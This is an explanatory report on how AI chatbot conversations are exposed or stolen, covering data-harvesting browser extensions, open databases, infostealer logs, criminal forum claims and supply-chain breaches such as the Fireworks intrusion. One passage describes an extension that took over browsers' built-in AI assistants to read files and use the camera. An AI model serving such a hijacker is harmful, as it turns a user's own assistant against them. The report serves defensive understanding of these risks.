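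Similar reports continued through the summer of 2026. In June, researchers at MalExt Sentry described two ad blockers with about 90,000 users in total. According to Daily Security Review's *PromptSnatcher Extensions Stole AI Chats From 90,000 Users*, both blocked adverts but also copied chats from eight AI platforms. In July, 24 Канал's *Шпион в браузере* (2026) reported that an extension called Prompt Optimizer – SecondBrain, with about 100,000 users, was stealing chats from nine platforms.

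### Similarweb and StayFocusd

Well-known companies also collect chats. Similarweb, which sells estimates of how many people visit websites, has an extension with about 1 million users. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Secure Annex found the extension could monitor AI conversations from May 2025. Like Urban VPN, the extension either read the page or intercepted the browser's messages, and it downloaded instructions for handling ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity.

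Similarweb was eventually much more open about this. On January 1, 2026, more than seven months after the monitoring began, it added a pop-up with its full terms, which made clear that it collected what people entered into AI tools. In its updated policy, which covers prompts, replies and attached files, Similarweb warns that it may collect sensitive data by accident. It wrote that it tries to filter out identifiers but can't guarantee that it removes all personal data.

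Secure Annex also named StayFocusd, which has 600,000 users and belongs to the analytics company Sensor Tower. The extension is meant to help people spend less time on distracting websites, so they have even less reason to expect it to collect their chats.

| Collector | What it copied | Users or installs | What it disclosed | Known or alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban VPN and three related products | Prompts, replies and session details from eight chatbots | About 8 million | Collection and sharing in the policy; a vague mention on the consent screen | Marketing analytics, according to its policy |
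| Two imitations of AITOPIA | ChatGPT and DeepSeek chats, addresses of open tabs | About 900,000 | Only "anonymous" analytics | Unknown |
| ChatGPT Ad Blocker | Copies of ChatGPT pages without long blocks of text | No figure | No disclosure reported | Data theft, according to DomainTools |
| PromptSnatcher ad blockers | Chats from eight platforms | About 90,000 | Researchers describe the copying as secret | Unknown |
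| Prompt Optimizer – SecondBrain | Chats from nine platforms | About 100,000 | 24 Канал describes the copying as secret | Unknown |
| Similarweb | Prompts, replies and attached files | About 1 million | Explicit policy and pop-up by January 2026 | Analysis of web traffic and engagement |
| StayFocusd | AI conversations | About 600,000 | No details reported | No details reported |

The trade in browsing data is older and larger than the trade in chats. qcontinuum's *Spying Chrome Extensions* found 287 Chrome extensions, with about 37.4 million installs in total, that sent out users' browsing histories. Similarweb was among the companies that received the data. Firms that already buy browsing data are obvious customers for chats. John Tuckner of Secure Annex expects more extension developers to add code from marketing companies to earn money.

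### What happened to the chats afterwards

The evidence that these extensions can copy chats is strong. Koi and OX Security both sell security products, but other researchers can check their findings because anyone can download an extension, read its code and watch which servers it contacts. Researchers usually can't see what happens to the chats after they reach the collector's server.

The best evidence of what happened to the data Urban VPN collected comes from the company itself. Its policy describes the transfer to BiScience and the commercial use of the resulting "insights", and its "Do not sell" page refers to selling. "Insights" could mean aggregate statistics, such as how many people ask chatbots about running shoes, or the conversations themselves. Koi wrote that the company sold users' conversations to advertisers, which goes further than the policy passages it quotes. Koi didn't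 identify a buyer or find any chats in a buyer's possession.

SC Media's *Expert flags misuse of AI chatbot messages* describes evidence that someone sells the text of users' chatbot conversations. Lee Dryburgh, an AI expert, searched a commercial platform used for "generative engine optimization", the business of getting brands mentioned in chatbots' answers. Companies in this business want to know what people ask chatbots. Dryburgh's 205 searches returned about 490 distinct prompts from at least 435 users, in 20 sensitive categories including medical diagnoses, money problems and immigration status. Some prompts contained names and dates of birth, and some came from healthcare workers who had pasted in patients' data.

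According to Dryburgh, the platform replaced users' identities with codes but kept the conversations in full. The codes do little to protect people who typed their own names. Dryburgh was looking for sensitive prompts, so the results don't show what share of the database is sensitive. Dryburgh believes that free extensions supply such data, but SC Media's summary doesn't name the platform or trace any of these prompts to Urban VPN, Similarweb or any other extension in the table.

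*Who's Listening?* (mr-branding, 2025), a blog post about a PCMag investigation, describes another company, the analytics startup Profound, which openly sells marketers access to anonymised records of prompts. Profound says it removes names and personal details and licenses the data from panels of people who have opted in. If so, this trade doesn't depend on covert extensions, although buyers may find it hard to check how a supplier got people to agree.

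There is even less evidence of what the covert collectors do with the data. OX Security says they could use it for corporate espionage, identity theft or targeted phishing, or sell it on criminal forums, but it doesn't report seeing any of these. Microsoft describes the apparent aim as continuing to collect data. The lack of known victims is only weak evidence that nobody has used the chats, because someone fooled by a fake hospital bill based on a stolen chat would have no obvious reason to suspect an extension.

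### Store rules, removals and lawsuits

Koi points out that Google's Chrome store rules ban developers from selling or transferring user data to data brokers. BiScience calls itself a data broker. The ban wouldn't protect anyone if developers could avoid it by owning the broker or being owned by one, though Urban VPN might argue that an affiliate isn't a third party. Similarweb's case is less clear. Tuckner wasn't sure whether it broke Google's rules that an extension should have a single purpose and not load code from elsewhere.

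Google can act on reports, but an extension with a "Featured" badge may still collect chats. OX Security reported the AITOPIA imitations on December 29, 2025, and Google replied the next day that it was reviewing them. Both were gone from the store by January 27, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900K users* (2026). Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported 18 high-risk extensions in 2026, and Google either removed them or warned their owners to fix the violations. Removing an extension from the store prevents new downloads but can't recover chats that its operators already have.

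Koi, OX Security, DomainTools and Microsoft mention no lawsuits or regulatory action against the publishers they investigated, but they all wrote within a few months of the discoveries, so there may have been cases since. The law is also unsettled. In May 2026, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reviewed lawsuits accusing AI companies of intercepting conversations and found that courts had ruled for both sides, with no clear rule.

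One of those lawsuits, *Valencia v. Invoca*, concerns software that records customers' phone calls to a company and analyses them with AI. Invoca argued that it was acting as part of the company that received the calls. In November 2025, a federal court in California rejected that argument for the time being and let the claim under the state's wiretapping law continue. The publisher of a VPN extension would find the argument harder to make, since no chatbot company hired it to record anything. It would probably rely on the user's consent instead, and a court would have to decide whether a phrase like "ChatAI communication" on a setup screen was enough to establish consent.

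### Permission limits and company allow-lists

Unit 42 advises people to give extensions as little access as possible. This helps when an extension requests more access than it needs. For example, a tool that changes the colours on one news site doesn't need to read ChatGPT. But an ad blocker or an AI sidebar often needs to read every page, so legitimate and malicious versions request the same permission. Slashdot's *ChatGPT Can Peek At Your Chrome Tabs Now* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own extension gained access to users' open tabs in October 2026, which makes such requests look even more normal.

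The AI features in browsers may also give extensions new ways to reach data. *How one extension hijacked 5 browsers' built-in AI* (Cubbins, 2026) reported that researchers had used a single extension to take over the assistants in Chrome, Edge and three other browsers. The extension could then use the assistants to read files and spy through the camera. Limits on which pages an extension can read offer less protection if it can get a more powerful assistant to read them.

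Companies can go further and block every extension that isn't on an approved list, as Mishcon de Reya recommends. Microsoft found that permissive company policies had helped the AITOPIA imitations spread. Blocking unapproved extensions would have stopped them on managed computers, unless someone had approved them by mistake, but not on employees' own laptops.

An allow-list normally approves an extension by name, though, and the code can change after approval. A company that carefully checked Urban VPN in June 2025 would have found no code for copying chats, approved the extension, and received that code in an automatic update in July. To catch this, the company would have to check each new version before installing it, which takes time and delays security fixes. For an individual, it is easier to use the chatbot in a separate browser profile with no extensions installed.

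## Case reports: stolen accounts, breached operators and open databases

Someone who uses a chatbot in a clean browser still has to trust everyone else who holds the conversation. Attackers can log in to the account with a stolen password, break into the operator or one of its suppliers, or open an unsecured database. News reports call all of these "leaks", but investigators know much more about some than others, so it helps to sort them into four levels.

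| Level | What the evidence shows | For the woman with the hospital bill |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Outsiders could have read the data | Her chat was in a database with no password |
| Confirmed access | Someone with no right to the data reached it | Server records show a stranger opening the database |
| Confirmed theft | Someone copied the data | Server records show the stranger downloading her chat |
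| Confirmed misuse | Someone used the data for a further purpose | She gets a fake bill for the right amount, and investigators trace it to the stolen chat |

An incident belongs at the highest level its evidence supports, and different data from one break-in can belong at different levels. Researchers who look at exposed data to report it don't count as attackers here, though some download a lot. A low level can also result from poor records, because the owner of an open database may be unable to tell who read it.

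On this scale, the covert browser extensions count as confirmed theft. The three providers that Dragos caught with canary keys count as confirmed misuse, because thieves tried the keys.

### Databases left open

In January 2025, as the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot was becoming famous, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet. It contained over a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys in plain text. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz got in touch. No evidence has emerged that anyone else read it first.

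A similar but larger case, from October 2026, involved 302.ai, a router that gives customers access to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that researchers at the news site Cybernews found 17.6 million of the company's files in a storage area on Microsoft's cloud that anyone could read. The researchers thought 302.ai had probably left it open by accident. The company took the files offline after the researchers contacted it, and they found no evidence that criminals had downloaded anything.

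Images, video and audio made up about 22.3 of the 22.7 terabytes. The chat logs numbered just over 144,000, less than 1% of the files, but some contained dates of birth, contact details and home addresses. More than 26,000 ZIP files held further conversation data, including attachments. Some of the logs came from the customer-support chatbot of a well-known sex doll manufacturer, whose customers had probably never heard of 302.ai.

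Other operators made equally simple mistakes. Malwarebytes' *When AI chatbots leak and how it happens* (2025) explains that Vyro AI, a developer in Pakistan, ran a database server without a password. Today's General Counsel's *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server* (2025) adds that the data included authentication tokens, which may let a thief into an account without its password. Two AI companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, left a server for streaming messages unprotected. BetaNews' *AI girlfriend apps leaked millions of intimate conversations and images* reports that the data showed some users had spent thousands of dollars on their virtual partners, and this information would be useful to anyone planning extortion.

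Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes users' messages to other companies' models, had misconfigured Firebase, Google's platform for building apps, so an outsider could easily register as an "authenticated" user and read the stored chats. 404 Media reported that the researcher who found the flaw, who goes by Harry, extracted a sample of a million messages from 60,000 users.

Bondu makes stuffed toys that talk to children. HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids* describes how anyone with a Gmail account could log in to Bondu's web console and read these conversations, along with the children's names, birth dates and family details. Bondu closed the console quickly and said it had found no sign of misuse beyond the researchers' visits. The chatbot company WotNot took over two months to close a storage area containing passports and medical records, according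 to TechRadar's *AI chatbot builder leaks hundreds of thousands of records online*.

The McHire case shows that the number of exposed records can be far larger than the number anyone has seen. McDonald's restaurants use McHire to recruit staff, and applicants talk to a chatbot called Olivia, made by Paradox.ai. In the summer of 2025, the researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry got into an old test account by typing "123456" as both the username and the password. They then found that changing a number in a request brought up another applicant's chat and contact details. These request numbers went up to about 64 million, which became the headline figure.

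Carroll and Curry opened only seven of the 64 million exposed records, five of which contained personal information. Paradox.ai fixed the problem within about a day of their report and said that nobody else had used the account.

Few of these headline figures count people.

| Service | Headline figure | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 1 million log entries | No figure |
| McHire | About 64 million records | No figure; one person can apply several times |
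| Vyro AI | 116GB of logs | No figure; over 150 million downloads claimed across its apps |
| Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat | Millions of messages; over 600,000 images and videos | Over 400,000 |
| Chat & Ask AI | 300 million messages | Over 25 million |
| Bondu | Over 50,000 chat logs | No figure |
| WotNot | 346,381 files | No figure |
| 302.ai | 17.6 million files | No figure |

### How common open chatbots are

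In *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, Marr describes how the security company Intruder scanned about a million internet services for open systems. Of more than 5,000 servers running Ollama, a program for hosting models on one's own machines, 31% responded to the message "Hello" without requiring a login.

That figure is weak evidence about chat logs, because Ollama doesn't store messages. Open WebUI, which gives people a chat window and keeps their history, is more relevant. Intruder found over 12,000 copies of it online, and only 24 (0.2%) had no login. It also found about 2,650 copies of Flowise, which companies use to build chatbots and connect them to other systems, and 92 (3.5%) had no login.

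A small share can still do serious damage. One open system exposed a user's conversations about old business software, and others exposed large numbers of sexual chats. An open Flowise system listed its stored credentials by name but hid the passwords. Marr points out that an intruder might still get at data through the tools the chatbot could already operate with those credentials.

### Chats that users had published themselves

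In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT users who created a link to a conversation could tick a box to let search engines find the conversation. At the end of July, reporters found about 4,500 such chats in Google's results, some about mental health or relationships. OpenAI removed the option almost immediately and called it a short-lived experiment. Daily Security Review's *Popular AI Chatbots Leak Sensitive User Data from Unsecured Server* lists the episode among earlier chatbot leaks.

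This exposure was unusual because users had created each link and ticked the box themselves. Nobody had broken in or left a server open. Many users probably thought they were sending a chat to a friend, and it was easy to tick the box without considering what "discoverable" would mean for a conversation about a divorce. OpenAI was right to remove the option, but calling the exposure a data breach would obscure how it differed from the 302.ai case, in which customers had no choice.

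xAI's users had less warning. In August 2025, *Forbes* reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with its chatbot Grok. Pressing the share button was enough to put a chat on a page they could find, and users weren't told.

Removing a chat from search results doesn't delete copies that others have already saved. *The Washington Post* analysed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations that had remained in the Internet Archive.

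### Stolen logins

An infostealer is malicious software that copies saved passwords, session cookies and keys from an infected computer. Criminals trade the data from each computer as a "log". A thief with a valid session cookie can get into an account without the password or the code sent to the user's phone, and changing the password doesn't always end the session.

Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT стал корпоративной утечкой*, summarises the best recent count. The security company SOCRadar analysed more than a million infostealer records connected with AI services and found over 80,000 company domains among them. It then looked closely at 482 large companies:

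- They accounted for 5,434 records, linked to about 1,500 work email addresses.
- 295 of them had appeared in the logs within the previous 90 days.
- 358 had lost logins or sessions for ChatGPT or other OpenAI services, which made up about 90% of the records.

Each of the 80,000 domains was counted because someone's login ended up in a log, perhaps from a home computer, so the figure is not a count of hacked companies. There were more than three records per email address, so counting records overstates the number of people. SOCRadar attributes OpenAI's large share to how many employees use ChatGPT, often without their employer's knowledge, and doesn't claim that ChatGPT is less secure.

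The security company Group-IB found 101,134 infected devices with saved ChatGPT logins in the year to May 2023. Comparing this older count with the newer total gives only a rough idea of growth, because Group-IB counted devices and included only ChatGPT.

Infostealers take whatever a computer has saved, so most of these thefts aren't aimed at chatbots. *Infostealers Harvest 1.7 Billion Credentials in Six Months* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that infostealers took 1.7 billion credentials for services of all kinds in the first half of 2026. Only a small share of those would give access to a chatbot account. Some criminals do target chatbot accounts specifically. *Fake OpenAI Billing Emails Target ChatGPT Users in Credential Harvesting Phishing Scam* (Ahmed, 2026) describes emails that pose as OpenAI billing notices to collect ChatGPT logins and payment details.

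A thief who gets into an employee's account can read its chat history, which might include source code, contracts and client details, and may also be able to open any connected email or cloud files. SOCRadar doesn't claim that this happened in every case, and its records can't show how often it did.

In one confirmed case of account misuse, thieves stole Claude sessions to use the victims' paid allowance. At the end of August 2026, Anthropic cancelled the stolen sessions, removed the affected users' saved payment methods and refunded charges it judged unauthorised. It blamed infostealers on users' computers. It is not known whether the thieves also read the victims' chats.

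*Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (The Hacker News, 2026) is mainly concerned with the tokens themselves. SOCRadar recommends keeping sessions short and treating an employee's appearance in a log as a sign that their computer is infected, since the malware will copy any new password.

### Claims on criminal forums

In February 2025, someone on the criminal site BreachForums claimed to have stolen data from OmniGPT, a service that gave subscribers access to several chatbots. The post advertised the email addresses and phone numbers of 30,000 users, more than 34 million lines of conversation, and links to files that users had uploaded. OmniGPT did not publicly confirm a break-in at the time.

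This case is hard to place on the scale. Samples of real chats would be good evidence that someone had copied data, but they wouldn't establish how much. The claimed 34 million lines would average more than 1,100 per user, which is possible if a single long reply fills dozens of lines. The case is best described as an alleged theft, since the figures come from the person who claims to have the data.

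In the same month, a forum user offered what they said were logins for more than 20 million OpenAI accounts, which suggested that someone had broken into OpenAI. The security company KELA checked a sample of 30 and found all of them among logins that infostealers had already taken. The sampled logins were real, but they gave no evidence of a break-in at OpenAI, and the figure of 20 million came only from the seller.

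Criminals can also leave their own chats exposed. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that in October 2026, SOCRadar found seven exposed servers linked to partners of two ransomware gangs. The servers held stolen credentials and 8,257 AI messages. Investigators may be able to learn from such records what thieves intend to do with stolen data, which is usually hard to find out.

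### Salesloft Drift

Drift, made by Salesloft, is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Companies can connect it to Salesforce, where many keep their customer records. The connection uses an OAuth token, a credential that lets one program access another without a password. Anyone who copies the token gets the same access as the chat agent.

The theft took several months to develop:

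1. Between March and June 2025, attackers had access to Salesloft's development platform and stole the tokens, according to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a law firm's alert to its clients.
2. From August 8 to at least August 18, they used the tokens to enter the Salesforce systems of Drift's customers. They counted the records in each one, then exported large amounts of data, including contact details and support cases.
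3. They searched the exported data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage company.
4. They deleted the export jobs, but the activity logs survived.

This account comes mainly from *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report by Google's threat intelligence group. The group concluded that the attackers were mainly after credentials. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all the tokens. Google later found that the attackers had also used Drift's email connection on August 9 to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that more than 700 organisations might be affected.

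Support cases, like chat logs, often contain credentials that people pasted in while asking for help. Cloudflare, one of the victims, searched its stolen support cases and found 104 of its access tokens. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had used them.

The theft is therefore confirmed, and its purpose is unusually clear. Larsen and colleagues don't report that the attackers used the credentials they found to break in elsewhere, so misuse remains unconfirmed. McDermott notes that some affected companies expected the thieves to use the stolen contact and support information in later attacks.

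Extortionists later targeted Salesforce's customers, but their connection to the Drift thefts is unclear. ShinyHunters, an extortion group, claimed to be behind those thefts. In October 2025, a group that included people using that name opened a website threatening to publish the data of 39 Salesforce customers unless it was paid, and Salesforce refused to pay. But most of the companies on the site had apparently lost their data in an earlier campaign, in which callers tricked employees into giving them access, so the demands are weak evidence of what happened to the records taken through Drift.

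### Fireworks and three of its customers

The clearest case of attackers using stolen AI conversations is the break-in at Fireworks AI, an inference provider with more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two incidents. On October 6, 2026, Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials to reach customers' stored secrets. On October 24, attackers got into its development machines through a cloud company that hosted those machines, and took more customer data.

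David (2026) reports in *Fireworks AI Breach* that three customers have traced incidents of their own to Fireworks. Uber lost drivers' licence details from a cloud storage area it had built for Fireworks. Its alerts didn't go off because the attacker was using Fireworks' valid credentials. Notion and Cursor lost conversations. No company has confirmed that a single intrusion caused all three losses.

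Notion, a workplace app, used Fireworks to classify employees' AI chats for Insights, a feature that shows administrators how their staff use AI. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks told Notion on November 2 that attackers had reached a small set of data, which turned out to be invented test data. On November 6, it warned that customer data might be involved. On November 8, it confirmed the final dataset, which included real chat transcripts. They came from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, and most had no label showing who had written them. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers accessed these transcripts, so this is a case of confirmed access at least.

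Chat logs without user labels can still expose someone who typed a name or a password into the chat, and a method like Lermen and colleagues' might identify some of the other writers.

Fireworks had promised Notion not to keep any data. *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Notion as saying it discovered that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used". This is hard to reconcile with Fireworks' statement, reported in the Chinese news article *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), that its inference service keeps nothing by default and that it had no evidence of leaked prompts or replies. The two accounts could both be true if the transcripts were in a stored dataset and the attackers never accessed live traffic, but neither company has given that explanation.

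For Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, the stolen conversations were a way in. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on November 13, describes the chain:

1. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage area containing records of coding sessions, which it was allowed to use for training. The attacker got the key from Fireworks and copied the records.
2. A few records contained working credentials that Cursor had failed to remove.
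3. With those credentials, the attacker got into several of Cursor's business tools and took archived source code, support emails, summaries of some coding conversations and more credentials, which users had sent to the support team.
4. On October 29, the attacker used a stolen credential to replace a popular extension, Anthropic's Claude Code, with a malicious copy in the marketplace that Cursor's users download from. It stayed there for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it.

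This is a confirmed case of misuse, and the attacker needed very little data. The theft exposed session records for fewer than 0.05% of users and credentials for fewer than 0.01% of customers. The share of users affected understates how serious the theft was, because a handful of forgotten passwords let the attacker reach thousands of other people's computers.

Cursor cancelled the key, replaced credentials across its internal systems, moved its traffic away from Fireworks and contacted everyone it knew was affected. The attacker's last known activity was a blocked attempt on November 1. The stolen records didn't include users who had switched on Privacy Mode, because Cursor hadn't kept their sessions for training.

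### Why thieves attack AI companies

Fireworks linked its attackers to a group that sells stolen access to language models at the owner's expense, a trade known as LLMjacking. Greig cites Google investigators who saw fraudulent charges at some organisations of more than $100,000 in one day and up to $1 million in total.

According to *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026), Fireworks was one of at least nine AI platforms that disclosed incidents in October 2026. Wiz, where Read and McCarthy work, later added three more. The public accounts describe attackers looking for stored keys, especially ones that gave access to AI models. One of the nine, the coding tool Warp, also disclosed that its breach had exposed AI agents' logs. Another, Zeabur, is shutting down because of its incident.

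Wiz tracked two keys stolen from one of these companies. Someone tested both within 30 minutes of the theft, then checked them at a low rate for days. On the fourth day, the thieves began using one heavily, making about 800,000 requests to AI models in thirty hours before the key was shut off. About 90% of the requests succeeded.

This suggests that many of the thieves wanted computing power and took conversations because they were stored nearby or might contain more keys. That is limited comfort to users, since the thieves can still sell the rest of the text later.

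### Which cases depended on AI

None of these attackers is known to have used prompt injection or extracted anything from a trained model. The causes were missing passwords, a default password, public storage, infected computers and stolen tokens, all of which security teams were dealing with long before chatbots existed. Making the models resist prompt injection would not have protected against any of these incidents.

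AI did affect what the attackers found and why they attacked. A website's support form would have collected far less about a child than Bondu's toy did. LLMjacking exists because access to good models is expensive and easy to resell, and some of the companies attacked in October think the thieves wanted the access to copy the models.

The attackers may also have used AI. Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp all reported signs of an "agent swarm", many AI agents working at once. A swarm could let a small group search more systems and test stolen keys faster. But attackers would still need a way in, and the companies that have said how it happened mostly describe stolen credentials, old systems or a weak supplier.

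### Evidence of state espionage

There is little public evidence of governments stealing chatbot users' conversations. Field Effect, a security company, wrote that Google had linked the Drift thefts to a group probably based in China. But in its own report, Google names no country and calls the group UNC6395, a label for attackers it hasn't identified.

McCarthy and Ramati (2026), in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, report a firmer link between a state and attacks on software suppliers. Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, tried to use the AI hacking tool ARTEX, which also appeared in the Dragos experiment, to reach other companies through the software they depend on. The reported targets were IT and software companies, and the account doesn't mention stolen chats.

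Spies would be hard to spot in this evidence. Victims mainly learn of a theft when the thief advertises the stolen data, runs up a large bill or demands payment, and spies have no reason to do any of these. Logs that a state orders a local company to hand over would never appear as a security incident.

### Which incidents become public

Open databases are probably overrepresented in public reports compared with break-ins that only the victim can see, because researchers can find open databases by scanning. Cybernews, which looks for unprotected servers and publishes the results, found four of the eight open databases in the table above. The way researchers scan also affects what they find. Intruder chose its targets partly by looking for web addresses beginning with names such as "ai" or "llm", so it would have missed a chatbot at an ordinary address.

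Several articles may also rest on one investigation. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) gives the same number of files as Tech Times UK, but the figure comes from Cybernews, so the second article doesn't independently confirm it. Similarly, the OECD's incident database has an entry for Bondu, *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026), and counting the entry and the press reports as separate incidents would inflate the total.

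Companies often disclose what the law requires. Uber filed notices with US state authorities after losing driver's licence details, which state breach laws commonly cover. Many of those laws would not require a notice for a leaked chat about a divorce if no name was attached. European law covers personal data of any kind, and Cornelißen reminds Notion's business customers that they may have only 72 hours to report a breach to the regulator. But a company can't report such a breach unless it knows that its chats contain personal data.

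Victims' first statements also tend to understate the damage. Fireworks first said it had no evidence that attackers had reached customers' datasets, but a month later it said they had. Google first described the Drift thefts as limited to Salesforce, then said two days later that they also included email. Both companies may have been honest throughout, because an investigation takes weeks and they have to say something on the first day.

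Thieves have the opposite incentive, since a bigger number raises the price of the data or frightens the victim. The OpenAI logins show how a seller can present old material as a new break-in. A thief who wants to keep using a stolen account has good reason to say nothing. Someone who logs in with a stolen session, reads a few months of chats and leaves would therefore probably appear in none of these reports.
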